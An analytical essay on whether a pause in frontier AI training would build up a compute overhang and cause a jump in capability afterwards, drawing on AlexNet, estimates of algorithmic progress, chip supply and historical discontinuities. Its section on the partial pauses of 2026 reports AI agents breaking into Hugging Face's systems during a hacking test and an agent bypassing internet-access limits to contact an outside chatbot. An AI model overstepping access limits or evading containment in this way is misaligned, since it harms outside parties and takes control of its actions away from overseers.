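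By the time of AlexNet, hardware was already holding the method back again. The Toronto team wrote that the memory on their graphics chips (GPUs) and the time they were willing to spend on training were the main limits on the size of their network. They added that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". Millions of other graphics cards existed, but nobody yet had a good way to train one network on thousands of them, or a reason to pay for it.

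### Was AlexNet a discontinuity?

According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, AlexNet fell short of the ten-year threshold for a discontinuity on each of three measures.

| How progress is measured | Size of the jump |
|---|---|
| Top-5 error | 3 years |
| Logarithm of the error | 4 years |
| 1 ÷ error | 6 years |

The scale matters because cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% is much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. For that reason, AI Impacts considers the second and third measures more plausible. It used the 16.4% result, but with the winning 15.3%, the largest of the three figures would rise only from six years to about seven, still below ten.

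The earlier rate is the weak point because it rests on just two contests, between which the winning error fell by 2.4 points. If the winning error in 2010 had been 1.2 points lower, AlexNet's jump on the 1 ÷ error scale would have equaled about 12 years of progress at the earlier rate instead of six, passing the ten-year threshold. A longer series might settle whether the jump was that large, but the older image contests used different pictures and categories.

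The change in the pace of progress is easier to see than the jump in 2012. The winning error fell by about 9% from 2010 to 2011. Within a year or two of AlexNet, most computer-vision researchers had switched to deep networks, and by 2015 better hardware, more layers and many new techniques had cut the error to a third of AlexNet's, a fall of about 31% a year. The error was then close to that of the better human annotator, which AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives as 5.1%. A forecaster who treated 2012 as a single jump and expected the old rate of progress to resume would have greatly overestimated the error in 2015.

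## Frontier AI: is compute the bottleneck, and would a pause store up a jump?

AlexNet's builders expected better results from waiting for faster chips. Their successors used faster chips, but also bought far more of them while improving their methods. A pause might stop one of these kinds of progress while another continues. To estimate the jump afterwards, we need to know how much cheaper hardware, bigger budgets and better design each contribute to progress in frontier AI (the most capable systems at any given time).

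### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

Training compute for notable AI systems has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Cheaper hardware explains only part of this growth. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) compares the cost of renting a Google chip in 2019 with that of renting Nvidia's H100 in 2024. The number of calculations a dollar could buy rose about 11-fold, or 1.6-fold a year.

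That is probably slightly too high, because the H100's quoted top speed relies on a shortcut that most training doesn't use. Without the shortcut, the total gain is half as large, or about 1.4-fold a year.

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and hardware performance per dollar grows 1.4- to 1.6-fold, spending on each training run must be growing about threefold a year. On a log scale, cheaper hardware accounts for 23–32% of the growth in compute, and bigger budgets account for the rest.

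Budgets are still growing at about that pace. In November 2026 *Our latest work*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also says that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

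### What would ten times the compute buy?

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide most of what we need for the ten-times test. They combined the scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into a single capability scale. They then looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Within a family, the models share the same methods and data but differ in how much compute Meta used to train them. The relationship is roughly

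capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the design.

The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 points. The best models have been improving by about 0.55 points a year, so ten times the compute is equivalent to about eight months of progress at the frontier. The lowest and highest k of the three families give a range of six to ten months.

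Cunningham and colleagues use a steeper relationship, in which ten times the compute adds about 15 points on Epoch AI's related capabilities index. That is almost the 16-point gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and its much later Claude Opus 4.8. But the researchers' slope comes from comparing many models, and those with more compute also tend to be newer and better designed. As with the regression on chess programs, some of the gain from better design is probably counted as an effect of compute.

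Either way, today's designs can make good use of more hardware, unlike the first baker's failed recipe. But compute doesn't seem to be the only bottleneck. Training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, so developers need about 18 months to increase it tenfold. On the estimate from the LLaMA models, that increase accounts for eight months of the progress made in that time, and better design accounts for the other ten.

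### How fast does design improve?

Researchers usually measure progress in AI design by how much the compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year. If it falls to a third, design has improved threefold. Design here normally includes training data as well as algorithms.

The usual historical estimate of algorithmic progress, about threefold a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which examined how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates, including this one, ranging from about threefold to fourfold a year. The figure is lower for image recognition. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year.

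Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that better design cuts the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. On their scale, better design has added about 0.297 points a year to the best models, and e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) is about 6. The estimate is very sensitive to k, the 0.168 in this formula, because if extra compute helps less, better design must explain more of the past progress. The LLaMA 2 family implies a fourfold gain and LLaMA 3.1 a twentyfold gain. The full range of uncertainty runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

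The highest figures measure a different quantity: how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimated this in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by tracking the least compute that any model had needed to reach each of a series of capability levels. The median rate of improvement was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold.

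Catching up is easier than leading because once someone has trained a large model, a developer can train a smaller one on its answers, a method called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of a larger model, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute.

MIRI's figures are also unstable. One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the rates for different capability levels ranged from about twofold to tens of thousands-fold a year, and suspected that two inefficient models had driven the result. Removing both lowered the average from 57-fold to 44-fold but left the median at 16. Newer models may also be better prepared for the benchmarks, and many now use more compute to answer questions, which training compute doesn't include. The post's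 own forecast was about 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance of being between 2 and 200.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7x |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | About 3x |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores of the best models | 6x (1–50x) |
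| Epoch AI | Best guess for all stages of training | 10x (2–50x) |
| MIRI | Matching an existing capability, 2023–2025 | 16–60x |

How much of the progress comes from design rather than compute depends on which row we use. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a threefold gain a year from design makes up 42% of the growth in effective input on a log scale. A sixfold gain makes up 54% and a tenfold gain 60%. MIRI's figures don't belong in this calculation because they describe followers who can copy a leader.

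Epoch AI admits it is hard to see how design could have improved tenfold a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3's design would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, yet the two models are fairly similar. Better data probably accounts for part of the difference. It may also be that many of the gains only appear in large training runs.

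### Savings that grow with scale

By the usual estimate, language models needed about 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2012 for the same performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which inventions produced this gain. The team trained small models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplied together, the separate savings came to 21.7-fold, but the measured saving from all the improvements combined was only 7.9-fold.

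The team then compared two kinds of network at several sizes. The older kind, the LSTM, processes a text one piece at a time, while the transformer processes a whole passage at once. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and nearly all leading language models now use it. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

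If this pattern extends to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which the team took as typical of notable models in 2023, the saving is about 352-fold. Dividing compute better between the size of the network and the amount of text it learns from saved about another 3.7-fold at that scale. On a log scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. In very small training runs, the total improvement was only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law implies over ten years.

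The team's LSTM experiments used less than a hundred-thousandth of that compute, so the 352-fold figure depends on the pattern continuing far beyond the measured range. The team also didn't test better data, and their study stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

A contest gives some independent support for slow progress at small scale. Entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips, using the same data. Gundlach estimates from the results that design at this scale improved about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, very close to the paper's figure for small models. The agreement is partly luck, because for 2019 to 2023, the years both cover, the estimated total gain is 6.8-fold from the contest and only 2.9-fold from the paper's experiments.

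If this account is right, some of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from using more compute. Making transformers larger looks like algorithmic progress of 63% a year when they are compared with an LSTM, but not when they are compared with a smaller transformer. A forecast that adds this progress to the effect of extra compute would therefore count the same gain twice. A company that resumes after a pause with ten times the compute gets the improvement that ten times the compute gives a transformer, and no additional saving.

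### Research on design also needs chips

Final training runs use a small part of an AI developer's compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training whose results OpenAI did not directly release. Researchers have found similar proportions at Chinese companies.

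This makes it difficult to say whether research or the cost of hardware holds AI back. OpenAI could have made its final runs much larger by doing fewer experiments. Its choice suggests that it expected to gain more from a better design than from a bigger run of the current one. But the experiments also used chips, so cheaper hardware would have sped up the research too.

It is unknown how far researchers could make do without those chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative cost of staff and compute, but their results were inconclusive. Gundlach and colleagues add that the most valuable designs may look unremarkable in small experiments. If so, a limit on compute would make them harder to discover as well as to use.

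AI systems could also do more of the research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. But METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that when AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, spending more than a few thousand dollars per attempt helped little. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index would have to make research about 15% more productive. A generous reading of Anthropic's staff survey gives 9%, although Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising.

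### Three kinds of pause

People on each side of the pause debate often have different policies in mind. One would cap the largest training runs but let companies keep selling AI, running smaller experiments and buying chips. Another would halt all AI research. The most restrictive would halt both AI research and the production of advanced chips.

We can compare them using the multiplying model, this time with estimated rates instead of invented ones. Suppose that without a pause, design improves threefold a year, hardware per dollar improves 1.5-fold, and spending triples. Effective input then grows 13.5-fold a year, or about 2,460-fold over three years. The table shows how much of this growth a developer would recover on the day a three-year pause ended if its training budget were still at the pre-pause level.

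| Policy | What keeps growing | Immediate gain | Share of missed growth (log scale) | Equivalent in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the largest training runs | Hardware per dollar and design | 15x to 91x | 34–58% | 1.0–1.7 |
| Halt to all AI research | Hardware per dollar | 3.4x | 16% | 0.5 |
| Halt to AI research and chip production | Nothing | None | 0% | 0 |

The range for a cap depends on how fast designs would improve under it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that designs have been improving threefold a year, while research staff and experimental compute have each been growing about threefold a year. If those inputs stopped growing, progress would probably slow. In the simplest model that fits these rates, a fixed research effort adds the same absolute amount to the quality of the design each year, so after three years the design would be 1 + 3 × ln 3, or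 about 4.3, times as good, instead of the 27 times that threefold yearly improvement would give. A cap on the largest runs wouldn't stop companies from hiring or from running more small experiments, so the actual improvement would probably be between 4.3 and 27 times.

Research under a cap could also store up a larger jump than the table shows. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case:

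capability = the smaller of design and compute × compute

Suppose design and compute both start at 100, so capability is 10,000. During the cap, researchers improve the design to 300 but can't use more compute, and capability stays at 10,000. When the cap ends, compute triples to 300 and capability rises ninefold to 90,000.

For that to happen, researchers would have to find designs that only work at a scale they can't test. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers might instead look for designs that make the most of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Progress would then continue during the cap, and the jump at the end would be smaller. A fixed cap would also become less restrictive every year. If designs became three times as compute-efficient each year, a model trained just under the cap after three years could match one that would have needed 27 times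 the permitted compute at the start.

We can't infer from MIRI's rates of 16- to 60-fold how fast that would happen for new capabilities, because no one would have trained the larger models that smaller ones could learn from. The rates matter more if the cap is below the size of existing models, because smaller developers could then reach today's frontier quickly without breaking the rule.

### The case for a jump

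The argument that a jump would follow is strongest for a cap. AI developers already have a design that improves with more compute, and the measurements above give a fair idea of how much. During a cap, they could keep improving that design and buying chips to serve customers. When the cap ended, they could start a much larger run by switching chips they already owned from serving customers to training, without first raising money or waiting for factories.

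The length of the cap matters too. During the six-month pause that Scott Alexander discussed in Astral Codex Ten, cheaper hardware would increase the computing power a dollar buys by only about 22%. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposes a pause, worried that a temporary stop followed by the removal of all limits would make a fast takeoff (a very rapid rise in AI's abilities) more likely.

One of her critics agreed with that prediction but said nobody was proposing such a policy. The proposals he had in mind would use the time to set up lasting international rules. Belrose doubted that enough countries would ever agree to them. They therefore disagree more about politics than about chips, specifically about whether the restriction would end suddenly, which is one of Stein-Perlman's conditions for an overhang. In his AI Impacts post, Stein-Perlman suggested a ceiling that rises gradually,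 or safety tests for each large training run, instead of a cap that expires.

Heninger's readers based their case on AI's dependence on compute. A reader of *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay from August 2023, estimated how large the jump would be. The reader expected a three-year pause on large training runs to bring 64 times more computing power per dollar, a 64-fold improvement in algorithms, and an eightfold increase in what companies would spend on one run. Together, these would make the first large run after the pause effectively about 32,000 times bigger.

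The figure for hardware is much too high. It assumes that Nvidia's graphics cards would become four times better every year, whereas the rental prices above suggest a three- to fourfold gain over the whole three years. With that correction, and with design improving threefold a year, the total is about 730-fold, which is still equivalent to two and a half of the three missed years of progress. But this total assumes that design research continues at full speed under the cap and that companies can immediately increase spending on a single run eightfold.

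Another reader thought that a pause on only the largest models would leave 90% of the overhang problem, because algorithms and hardware would improve almost as much as before, but accepted that this argument fails for a thorough halt to research. Based on the table, 90% appears too high unless budgets for large runs also recover immediately.

### The case against a jump

Heninger's historical search gives some reason to doubt that a pause would lead to a jump in AI progress afterward, but it includes too few bans that ended completely to settle the question. The better objections are based on how AI companies work.

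Stein-Perlman's main argument is that developers learn by training models of each size in turn. He expected a training run of 10^28 operations to go better if the same company had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. Larger runs bring new problems, such as coordinating many more chips and dealing with their failures. A company that skipped several sizes might have to solve these problems all at once, and could waste much of its new compute. He didn't claim to know how much this would matter.

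He also listed several ways in which AI progress speeds up further progress. For example, better AI tools may speed up research, and people who use AI products generate data that helps developers train the next models. A halt to all research and new products would weaken these effects, but a cap on the largest runs would leave many of them in place. Stein-Perlman noted that AI progress could also slow further progress if frightening new abilities turned the public or governments against AI, and a pause would delay those abilities too.

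*Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that a pause would reduce demand for nearly everything AI progress needs, including chips, research, supporting tools and new staff. Many of these also depend on one another, so developers would have to rebuild them in order. If a pause stopped only one input while the others kept growing, its author would be much less surprised by a sharp jump.

The essay also considers how quickly developers would have to catch up for a pause to do harm. Suppose AI would normally take two years to go from its first dangerous abilities to far more dangerous ones. If this still took two years after a pause, safety researchers would have just as long to study these systems. They would lose a lot of that time only if the catch-up took a few months. The essay calls this unlikely, and points out that the pause itself would have given everyone extra time beforehand.

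This usefully corrects arguments that only calculate a jump in compute, but the time needed differs between policies. After a halt to research, developers would have to rehire people and relearn old skills. Under a cap, the same engineers would still be running large numbers of chips every day. They could probably attempt a much larger run within months after the cap was lifted, although it might not go well at first.

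The two sides also disagreed about a chip shortage in 2023. The author took it as strong evidence against a jump, because it showed that manufacturers were cautious about expanding even during a boom. A reader thought it was evidence for a jump, since companies short of chips would use any that built up. The shortage partly supports both views, because it suggests that more hardware would be useful and that factories can't supply it quickly. Whether a pause eases the shortage depends on whether customers keep ordering.

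### Who would keep buying the chips?

In 2012, video games paid for the chips that neural-network researchers used, but Nvidia now earns most of its revenue from data centres. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, they brought in $89.0 billion of its $96.2 billion revenue, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). All its other markets, including games, brought in about 7%. One reader who replied to the essay's author still assumed that games paid for the chips, and described Nvidia as a maker of video game graphics cards.

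Most of this revenue probably depends on AI, though some data-centre chips do other work. Heninger was therefore right that a complete ban on AI would remove most of the demand for advanced chips. His argument applies less well to a ban on AI progress because, as the reader also pointed out, people would go on using existing AI during a pause, and companies would still want chips to run it. This is a better objection than the one about games. Demand would probably grow more slowly, since new abilities attract new customers.

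Slower growth would still leave a lot of hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. At any moment, manufacturers are therefore adding capacity at a yearly rate of about 1.2 times the existing stock (ln 3.3 ≈ 1.2).

| Chip production during a three-year pause | Computing capacity at the end, compared with the start |
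|---|---|
| Keeps growing as before | 36x |
| Stays at its starting level | 4.6x |
| Falls by half | 2.8x |
| Stops | 1x |

These figures are slightly too high because they ignore old chips that fail or become too expensive to run. They show that the world's capacity would more than quadruple in three years even if chip production stopped growing. AI's dominance of the chip market greatly reduces the overhang, but only a collapse in orders would remove it.

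The stock of chips also limits how much compute a company can buy, whatever its budget. If a company returned to its old spending path immediately after a three-year halt, and compute per dollar had also improved 1.5-fold a year, it would try to buy about 90 times as much compute as before. If the world's capacity had grown only 4.6-fold, other users would be running most of those chips, and the company's offers would mainly drive up prices.

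A developer could get some of the same effect from its own chips. If final training runs used a tenth of its research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, it could make them up to ten times larger by stopping its experiments. It could do this without a pause, and even if chip production had stopped, so the bottom row of each table doesn't rule out a jump. The developer would give up research on its next design to get a bigger version of the current one.

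One reader of the essay preferred a pause aimed at the most advanced chip factories, because nobody can quickly make up for a large factory that opens five years late. That seems right. Of the three policies, halting both chip production and research would lead to the smallest jump when the pause ended, and growth afterwards would depend partly on how fast companies could build factories.

### The partial pauses of 2026

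In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the pause lasted two weeks and covered training meant to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

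These interruptions stopped only part of each company's work. Research and hardware purchases continued, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter as its pause. We would expect a company to keep buying hardware if it thinks a pause will be short, so these purchases aren't good evidence about the chip market during a ban lasting several years.

The pauses were also too brief to reveal much about catch-up growth. At a growth rate of 13.5-fold a year, two weeks of progress increases effective input by only about 10%. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how quickly their capability scale could detect a change in the pace of progress. Detecting a doubling of the pace took two to three months, and on average the test gave a false alarm in 38% of simulations where nothing had changed. A company could therefore have fully made up two lost weeks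 without outsiders being able to tell.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large run, as AFP reports in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The release wasn't a sign of catch-up growth either. Six days is very little time to train, test and release a model, so most of the work must have come before the restart.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in its additional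 safeguards. OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

This came closer to a halt on frontier research, but only at one company, and its rivals could carry on. By 17 November Epoch AI had tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work. The model reached outside users within eight weeks of the announcement, so the pause doesn't seem to have held OpenAI back for long. But OpenAI may have done much of the training before the pause, in which case the date is weak evidence of how fast it progressed afterwards.

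## How often technologies wait, and how often they jump

We can't use the cases so far to estimate how often technologies wait or jump, because people mostly study a technology's history when something dramatic happened in it. An estimate requires counting across many technologies, including those with uneventful histories. A few people have tried this, with fairly rough methods.

### When does the wait begin?

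In 2026, Brian Potter, who writes about industrial history, tried to measure how long inventions wait. He asked an AI model for the earliest date at which each of 190 inventions would have been feasible, and got a range of dates for 166 of them. The wait is the time between when an invention became feasible and when somebody made it.

This method covers many inventions with little work, but the estimated waits are only as good as the model's judgement. A model trained on histories of technology will probably reproduce historians' mistakes. It also has hindsight, so it may underestimate how hard an idea was to find, which would make the wait look too long. The 24 inventions without a range may differ from the rest, perhaps because their histories are obscure. If historians independently dated twenty of the inventions, chosen at random, we would know better how far to trust the other dates.

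A bigger problem for studying overhangs is that an invention can be technically feasible long before it is affordable. Cireşan's best digit-reading network would have taken about ten years to train on a late-1990s processor. If that counts as feasible, the wait until 2010 was more than a decade, but it was three years if we count from 2007, when graphics chips became practical to program. So a long wait after technical feasibility may mean that research was hard or that hardware was expensive.

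Jason Crawford's rule on Roots of Progress would measure the wait from a later date, because it also requires a market. He expects the wait from then on to depend on how many people are working on such problems, how quickly they share results, how big the market is and whether society disapproves. He thinks waits of centuries were normal before 1700. He is not surprised by the gap of more than 50 years between Thomas Newcomen's steam engine and James Watt's, or by the decade or more between the discovery of penicillin in mould and its development into a drug. He thinks the small market is enough to explain why wheels on suitcases arrived late.

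The waits in the earlier cases were ordinary by these standards: seven to ten years for the aeroplane, about ten for optical fibre and at most five for neural networks on graphics chips.

But an ordinary wait can build up a large surplus if the hardware improves quickly. By Chanute's figures, the power-to-weight ratio of steam engines improved about 3.3-fold per decade, whereas chips that double in performance per dollar every two years improve 32-fold in the same time.

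### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is the biggest attempt to count jumps. It measures how many years ahead of the previous trend each advance arrived. Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600, and the record had been rising by 2 a year. A new record of 800 would be 100 years of progress in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years.

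The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. They called a discontinuity large if it was worth at least 100 years of progress, and robust if they judged that it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

| | Ten years or more | 100 years or more | 100 years or more, and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |

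Large, robust jumps appeared in 32% of the trends. We should expect a much lower rate for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts (2019) says it had no formal procedure for choosing cases and that the set is probably heavily skewed towards large discontinuities. Even so, the trends for chess programs and AlexNet contained no jump of ten years or more.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, goes through the ten events and suggests what might have caused them.

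| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 | Start of a century of pyramid building |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Cable replaced ships |
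| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | New funding after a failure |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Unusual military demand |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aeroplanes gained enough range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 | New theory of bridge design, busy crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 | New physics, huge investment |
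| Soviet R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets gained enough range |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature for superconductivity | 140 | New class of material |

Several of these jumps happened because a machine had to pass a threshold before it counted. The Wrights' 1903 aeroplane could fly at about 30 mph, a speed the record-holding ocean liner would average only about six years later, but it could not cross the Atlantic. Aeroplanes got faster every year without affecting the record for crossing the ocean, and by the time one could fly that far, it was about four times as fast as a liner.

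The ballistic missile was even less likely to arrive gradually, because it is unpowered for most of its flight and must gain enough speed early on to coast to its target. Grace calculates that the shortest Atlantic crossing needs about 7,000 knots, which was hundreds of years ahead of the trend for aircraft. Anyone following rocket speeds in the early 1950s could have predicted a jump, even though the record for crossing the Atlantic showed no sign of one.

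The size of a jump also depends on what we measure and how we extend the trend. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of the trend if we assume ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. If we instead extend the accelerating growth of the Royal Navy's ships, the jump is only 11 or 13 years.

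Trends in features of individual products, such as ship size or building height, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. Someone with enough money can usually build a bigger ship, whether or not anyone needs it. Grace also found fewer discontinuities in measures of how well a technology did its main job, and forecasters usually care most about those measures.

### Fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list

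To avoid favoring technologies that had jumped, Nuño Sempere took the 50 in *A prior for technological discontinuities* from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, which presumably wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not.

He classed the discontinuities in 12 of the 50 technologies (24%) as big. They were aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, cars, transistors and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. Sampling error alone means the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 37%.

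The larger uncertainty is in Sempere's judgements, which he based mostly on each technology's Wikipedia article. He suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. One critic doubted several of the 12. For example, petroleum use rose quickly after 1850, but that may only show that people switched to a better fuel, not that heating or lighting suddenly improved. Sempere counted transistors because of the MOSFET, the type that made modern chips possible. But he admits that the first MOSFETs were worse than their rivals, and another critic pointed out that growth in computing power per dollar barely changed when engineers invented them.

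A reader made the more sweeping objection that the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress is almost useless. The reader argued that with enough hindsight and enough variables, somebody can always find a graph on which an upheaval looks smooth, and asked whether progress in large ships would have seemed continuous to the Aztecs. Sempere answered that he had not gone looking for smooth graphs, and that if he had, the true number of jumps would be higher than 12. That reply addresses the charge of undercounting, but not the reader's other point, that a smooth trend can still overwhelm people who weren't following it.

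Sempere guessed that a third of his 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test of being large and robust, which would leave four, or 8% of the sample. He based the fraction on AI Impacts' 32%, but an AI Impacts researcher replied that this figure applies to cases that had already survived some screening. Of the eight technologies that both studies covered, the researcher found that AI Impacts had confirmed three as large and robust, or about 42% after leaving out one that Sempere had marked only as a "maybe". With this fraction, five of the 12 would pass instead of four, which is only a small difference, and eight cases are too few to settle the fraction.

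To turn this into a yearly rate, Sempere measured how long each technology had existed before its first big jump. Excluding printing, the waits ranged from 13 to 163 years and averaged 88, so he estimated that a technology that jumps at some point has roughly a 1% chance each year of making its first big jump. He counted from 1750 for any technology older than that, so the longest wait, for cars, runs from 1750 to Henry Ford's mass production in 1913. Crawford would surely count from a later date, since nobody in 1750 could have built a practical car. A later start would shorten the average wait and raise the estimated yearly rate.

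### Was cheap hardware waiting?

None of AI Impacts' ten large, robust jumps is a clear case of cheap hardware waiting for a design. Three come fairly close.

The *Great Eastern*, which laid the second telegraph cable, had lost money carrying passengers for years before its owners sold it in 1864. But Grace doubts that the job needed such a huge ship, and attributes most of the eight-year delay after the first cable to a lack of support. Research was also a problem at first. According to *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022), the first cable failed because its engineers disagreed about how signals travel through very long cables. The spare ship probably made the second attempt easier, but the lack of one wasn't the main cause of the delay.

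The 1919 transatlantic flight looks more like an overhang after an outside pause. The Daily Mail had offered a large prize for the crossing but suspended it during the First World War. When the contest resumed, the winners flew a modified bomber, a type of aircraft that had improved greatly because of the war. Heninger's post doesn't discuss this case. A jump would probably have happened without the war, though a smaller one, because even an aeroplane only twice as fast as a liner would have been more than a century ahead of the trend for ships.

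The third is the Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time but not worth building, because it fired only a small shell and was too inaccurate to target anything smaller than a city. If so, the delay was due to a lack of demand, which ended when the German army wanted to frighten Parisians.

Nuclear weapons were the opposite of an overhang, since they required extremely scarce materials and a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The superconductor was held back because researchers didn't know what to try. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold, and physicists had taken the leading theory to rule them out above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C). The new material worked at more than 90 kelvin. More laboratory equipment might have helped somebody find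 it sooner, but it couldn't have raised the temperature at which a given material superconducts.

Printing fits the idea of an overhang better than any of the ten. Water-powered mills had made paper cheap in Europe from the 13th century, well before Johannes Gutenberg worked out how to cast metal type in quantity around 1450. Like the unused capacity in glass fibre, cheap paper was available before the design that made better use of it. But AI Impacts did not count printing as a robust jump. Book prices fell sharply after Gutenberg, though they had apparently fallen about as much when paper replaced parchment. The change is clearer in the number of books published, which went from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43.

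### Does a wait make a jump more likely?

In his AI Impacts post, Heninger says that discontinuities are more likely to come after accelerating growth than after a pause. He gives no count, but the ten large jumps provide a rough check.

| Progress just before the jump | Events |
|---|---|
| Fast or accelerating | *Great Eastern*, first telegraph, transatlantic flight, R-7 missile, superconductor |
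| Slow for a long time | Pyramid of Djoser, nuclear weapons |
| Halted for several years | Second telegraph |
| Hard to classify | Paris Gun, George Washington Bridge |

This supports him, although the sorting is debatable. For example, the superconductor is in the first row only because a related material had set a record the year before. The result is a little more impressive because measuring jumps in years favours slow trends, as with the land speed record.

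Korzekwa noticed the same pattern when he investigated possible discontinuities. Lesser-known advances often came shortly before the famous one, which shrank or erased the apparent jump. The laser arrived in 1960, but in the 1940s explosive flashes had already produced far brighter light than earlier lamps. He adds that these lesser-known advances often followed a long stagnation. So a technology can wait for decades, start to improve, and then jump, and it would count as evidence for acceleration despite the wait. But Korzekwa thinks the pattern may exist simply because most technology was speeding up between 1700 and 2000.

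Heninger's remark is about what usually comes before a jump, but a forecaster looking at a stalled technology needs to know what usually comes after a stall. The two can be very different. Suppose five of 100 technologies stall for some years, and two of those five later jump, as do ten of the other 95. Only two of the 12 jumps followed a stall, but 40% of the stalled technologies jumped, compared with about 11% of the others.

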